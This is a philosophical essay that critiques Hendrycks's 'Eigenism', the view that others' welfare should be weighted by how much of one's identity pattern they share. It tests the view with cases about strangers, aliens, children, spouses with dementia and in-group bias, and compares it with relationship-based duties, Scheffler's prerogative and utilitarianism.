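Small reasons can add up, though. Suppose your pattern has a million bits, and a stranger happens to share a thousand of your quirks, one bit each, that nobody else has. The stranger gets half the credit for each, for a total weight of 0.0005, which is more than four times Hendrycks's estimate for an acquaintance. He could avoid this result by ignoring likeness that arises by chance, as the entropy-based version of his formula does, but then resemblance itself would no longer be the reason to care.

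A defender could instead count only deeper traits, such as values, so that a shared favourite colour would make no difference. But a thief may share more values with another thief than with an honest neighbour, and this gives him no reason to count the neighbour's welfare for less. If the theory counts only good values, people get extra weight for their goodness, and the thief should give the neighbour more weight than the other thief even though she is less like him.

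The critic also imagines two alien species that are alike except that one has two limbs and the other three. If "limbs" means arms, the two-limbed species is presumably a little closer to us psychologically, so it gets more weight.

Hendrycks leaves open the option of restricting the identity pattern to psychological content. This would help in the case of the humanlike brain, because aliens with identical mental lives would get equal weight however different their brains were. It wouldn't help in the case of the limbs, because they affect how the aliens think. One could restrict the pattern further, to mental capacities that matter for welfare, such as the capacity to suffer. But the two species have these capacities to the same degree, and once we know how much each can suffer, we don't need to ask how much it resembles us.

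A better reply from defenders is that similarity weights vary from agent to agent. Eigenism implies that humans have more reason to favour two-limbed aliens, and that three-limbed visitors would have more reason to favour the others, without implying that either species matters more in itself. But this doesn't make resemblance a good reason for anyone's choice. If a human doctor had a single dose of painkiller and two equally injured patients, one from each species, tossing a coin would be fairer than giving the dose to the two-limbed patient because that patient was more like her.

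### Children and spouses

The critic adds a stranger's child to Hendrycks's case of the parent at a burning building, and supposes that this child resembles the parent more than her own does. If resemblance determines the weights, she should save the stranger's child. She would also have more reason to help whichever of her own children resembles her more, which most people would think unfair. If her weights on two children are 0.05 and 0.03, she should prefer a benefit of 10 units for the first to a benefit of 15 for the second, since 0.5 is more than 0.45.

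Hendrycks has a good reply to the case of the stranger's child. A parent's own child shares her daily life and causal history as well as her values, and Hendrycks's estimates rest mostly on shared time and experience, so the stranger's child gets almost no weight. But this reply relies on history instead of resemblance, and it makes it hard to explain why newborns matter so much to their parents, since a mother has one day of history with a day-old baby and years with her colleagues. The critic also asks why a baby would share a parent's psychology at all, and whether an adopted baby would share less.

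The history that the mother and baby will share doesn't seem to explain her special reason to care about her own baby. Suppose a fire breaks out in the maternity ward, she can carry only one baby to safety, and she will raise whichever baby she saves. She can expect as much shared history with either baby, yet her reason to save her own seems just as strong.

Shared history can also disappear. If dementia destroyed 90 percent of what a wife carried of her husband's pattern, her weight would fall from Hendrycks's estimate of 0.093 to about 0.009, less than half his estimate for a best friend. The critic asks whether she would then matter barely more than any other dementia patient. This seems exaggerated unless almost nothing of the shared history survives, because on these figures she would still count for over a billion times as much as a stranger. But the weighting does imply that her husband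 has only a tenth of his former reason to visit her, and a husband who visits every day doesn't usually think so.

### Helping people for their own sake

Under Eigenism, a husband has reason to help his wife because she carries part of him. The critic objects that the husband should help her for her own sake, and regards the theory as egoism with a larger self. The critic asks us to suppose someone proved that each person is a unique, separate soul. The self would then no longer extend into other people, so by the theory's own reasoning we should care only about ourselves, but few of us would love our families any less.

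Hendrycks is less of an egoist than this suggests. In his formula, the wife's welfare counts directly, even if it never affects the husband's feelings. He also says that connectedness need not be a matter of identity, so he could keep the same weights even if we turned out to be separate souls. But he would lose his argument for those weights, because it depends on the claim that caring for others is part of caring for oneself.

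The objection about motives is harder to answer. Unlike an evolutionary explanation of love, Hendrycks's theory is about people's reasons, and he summarises it as "Love is enlarged self-concern." On his estimates, a child carries about a twelfth of a parent's identity. If a father gave this as his reason for pulling his daughter out of a river, we would think he had misunderstood what was at stake.

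### Ethics or extended self-interest

Some people would call it a form of self-interest to weight others' welfare by how closely their minds resemble one's own, however far those weights extend. Suppose Asha and Ben each gain 1 unit of welfare from a plate of bacon, and producing each plate reduces a pig's welfare by 50 units. Each gives the pig's welfare a hundredth of the weight they give their own. The bacon is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 to each of them, so both eat it.

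Asha thinks that the pig's suffering is as important as anyone else's, but she gives most of the weight to her own life:

U = 0.99 × her own welfare + 0.01 × everyone's total welfare

The total includes both her and the pig. Ben thinks that the pig's suffering is less important because its mind is so unlike his.

Asha and Ben make the same choice at breakfast, but they would disagree on a committee deciding about pig farming on everyone's behalf. Asha can drop the part of her formula that favours herself, leaving a sum that any other member could also use. Since the pig loses more than the diners gain, she votes against the farm. Ben's low weight on the pig is part of his idea of what makes the world better, and a member with a more piglike mind would reach a different idea by the same method. If Ben's weights defined what is good for everyone, he would have more say in the definition than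 anyone else.

That doesn't show that an ethical principle must be impartial. "Parents should care for their own children" also requires different people to favour different children, and most of us regard it as a moral principle. Hendrycks argues that a norm needs a kind of symmetry to win wide support. "Everyone should favour those who resemble them" has that symmetry, whereas "everyone should help me" lacks it and so gives other people little reason to agree.

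Even a symmetrical rule can leave some people badly off. Nearly every child has someone who acts as a parent, so the rule about parents gives them someone who puts them first. But a person with a very unusual mind may not closely resemble anyone, so she would have good reason to reject a rule that made everyone care less about her.

Hendrycks accepts that his theory is about self-interest, because he thinks morality is extended self-interest. He claims that "Shared information determines your moral obligations", and the critic's cases test that claim. The example of the two alien species would hardly count against him if he claimed only to describe what an agent wants when it cares about its own pattern, since an agent can want all sorts of things.

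### Sufferers with nothing in common with us

Under Eigenism, a conscious being that shares no information with us has a weight of zero, however much it suffers. A defender could reply that no such being exists, because anything that suffers shares at least that with us. Hendrycks says that in his estimates the weights never quite reach zero.

His redundancy penalty means this reply has almost no force in practice. His model includes about 10 billion billion beings, counting insects. If 1 percent of your pattern is common to all of them, each gets a weight of 10⁻²¹ for that part. A century of agony for one of these beings, a thousand times as intense as an itch, would then count for less than one second of your own itch.

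Hendrycks appeals to social norms against cruelty. He also thinks persons deserve special restraint because they maintain a "continuation commons", a pool of resources that later generations could use to preserve or restore earlier minds. Both arguments may give little protection to a creature that can't take part in such norms or help maintain the commons.

A better repair is to give every being a basic weight, m, and add something for connectedness, as in the earlier formula s_ij = m + k r_ij. The sufferer then counts for at least m. But resemblance doesn't explain the basic weight. Someone who makes this repair has accepted that welfare matters no matter whose it is, and needs resemblance only to explain why some beings should get more than m.

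### Favouring one's own group

Race carries very little weight in Eigenism, so Hendrycks says the theory is not classic tribalism. If race is one bit in a pattern of a billion, and a billion people share that bit, then race adds less than two parts in a million to his estimate for a foreign stranger, though his critic thinks it should add nothing.

Culture makes a much greater difference. On Hendrycks's estimates, a stranger from your own culture gets about 12 times the weight of a foreign stranger. Both weights are tiny compared with your own, but only their ratio matters when you choose between strangers, as voters and officials often do. Suppose a policy would give 3 units of welfare to each of the 300 million people in your culture and take 1 unit from each of 7.8 billion foreigners. Total welfare would fall by 6.9 billion units, but the weighted sum would rise, because the gains would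 count for about 0.007 and the losses for about 0.005.

The best defence of the higher weight is probably that many people think it is fine to care more about one's compatriots. But they usually think so because citizens share institutions, pay taxes and provide services for one another. Those reasons don't extend to someone in a distant country who grew up with the same language and stories. Most people also don't think patriotism justifies making billions of foreigners worse off. Hendrycks's social reasons not to harm people would give those foreigners little protection, because they are weakest when the victims are far away and powerless.

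### Other grounds for partiality

In September 2026, after these objections appeared, AI Frontiers recommended Eigenism as a balance between utilitarian impartiality and selfishness. AI Frontiers argued mainly against utilitarianism and didn't answer the critic's counterexamples, but other theories also allow people to favour their families.

On one view, relationships themselves create special duties. A mother owes her daughter more than she owes other children because she is the girl's parent. She owes her this from the day the girl is born or adopted, however little they resemble each other. A husband still owes something to a wife who no longer recognises him because of the life they have shared.

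Hendrycks complains that philosophers usually defend each of these duties with a separate argument, whereas Eigenism derives them all from one formula. That would be an advantage if the formula produced the right duties, but newborns and spouses with dementia are difficult cases for it. Defenders of the relationship view, meanwhile, have to explain why friendship creates duties but membership of a criminal gang doesn't, and their view doesn't specify how many strangers' lives would outweigh one child's.

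The philosopher Samuel Scheffler proposed that people may give extra weight to their own interests but don't have to. Suppose a woman may count her own welfare 10 times as much as a stranger's. She may then refuse to give up 2 units to bring a stranger 15, because her 2 units count for 20, but she may also choose to help. A theory like Eigenism instead gives the stranger's welfare a fixed weight. If that weight is 1/10, helping changes her utility by −2 + 1.5 = −0.5, so the theory implies that she shouldn't help. The critic objects to this result because most people think helping strangers is good even when it isn't obligatory.

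Scheffler's permission also still protects people who live among others very like themselves. As the critic points out, if strangers were very similar to you, similarity weighting would no longer limit what morality could demand of you. Under Scheffler's rule, you could still count your own welfare 10 times. Hendrycks dislikes the idea that partiality is only a "hall pass" from an impartial ideal, and wants partiality to be the ideal. His complaint has some force for families. If a parent left her child in a burning building to save two strangers, most people would think she had wronged the child, not merely declined to use a permission.

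Utilitarians can explain why we care more about the people we know without accepting that those people matter more. When you get to know a colleague, you may discover that she is funny and brave, and that her plans are worth caring about. These things were true before you met her. If they give you reason to wish her well, you were indifferent earlier because you didn't know about them. On this view, we should raise our concern for strangers to the level we feel for people close to us, so nobody has to love their family less.

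An AI Frontiers essay reports that the philosopher Peter Singer admires Paul Farmer, a physician who called it a "failure of empathy" that he loved his own daughter more than other children. The essay says that many people find utilitarian impartiality chilling. But if Farmer did fail, his failure could be that he loved other children too little.

This view also suggests why resemblance affects us so strongly. We quickly see what is good about someone who laughs at the same jokes we do, but may need years to see it in someone who doesn't. Resemblance could then help us notice reasons to care about a person without itself being a reason.

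But knowing someone better doesn't always give us more reason to care about them. We can get to know a neighbour well and only find them tiresome. And if the parent at the burning building should care about the two strangers as much as she cares about her child, she should save them instead. Anyone who thinks she may save her child needs a further reason, such as a parental duty or a permission like Scheffler's.
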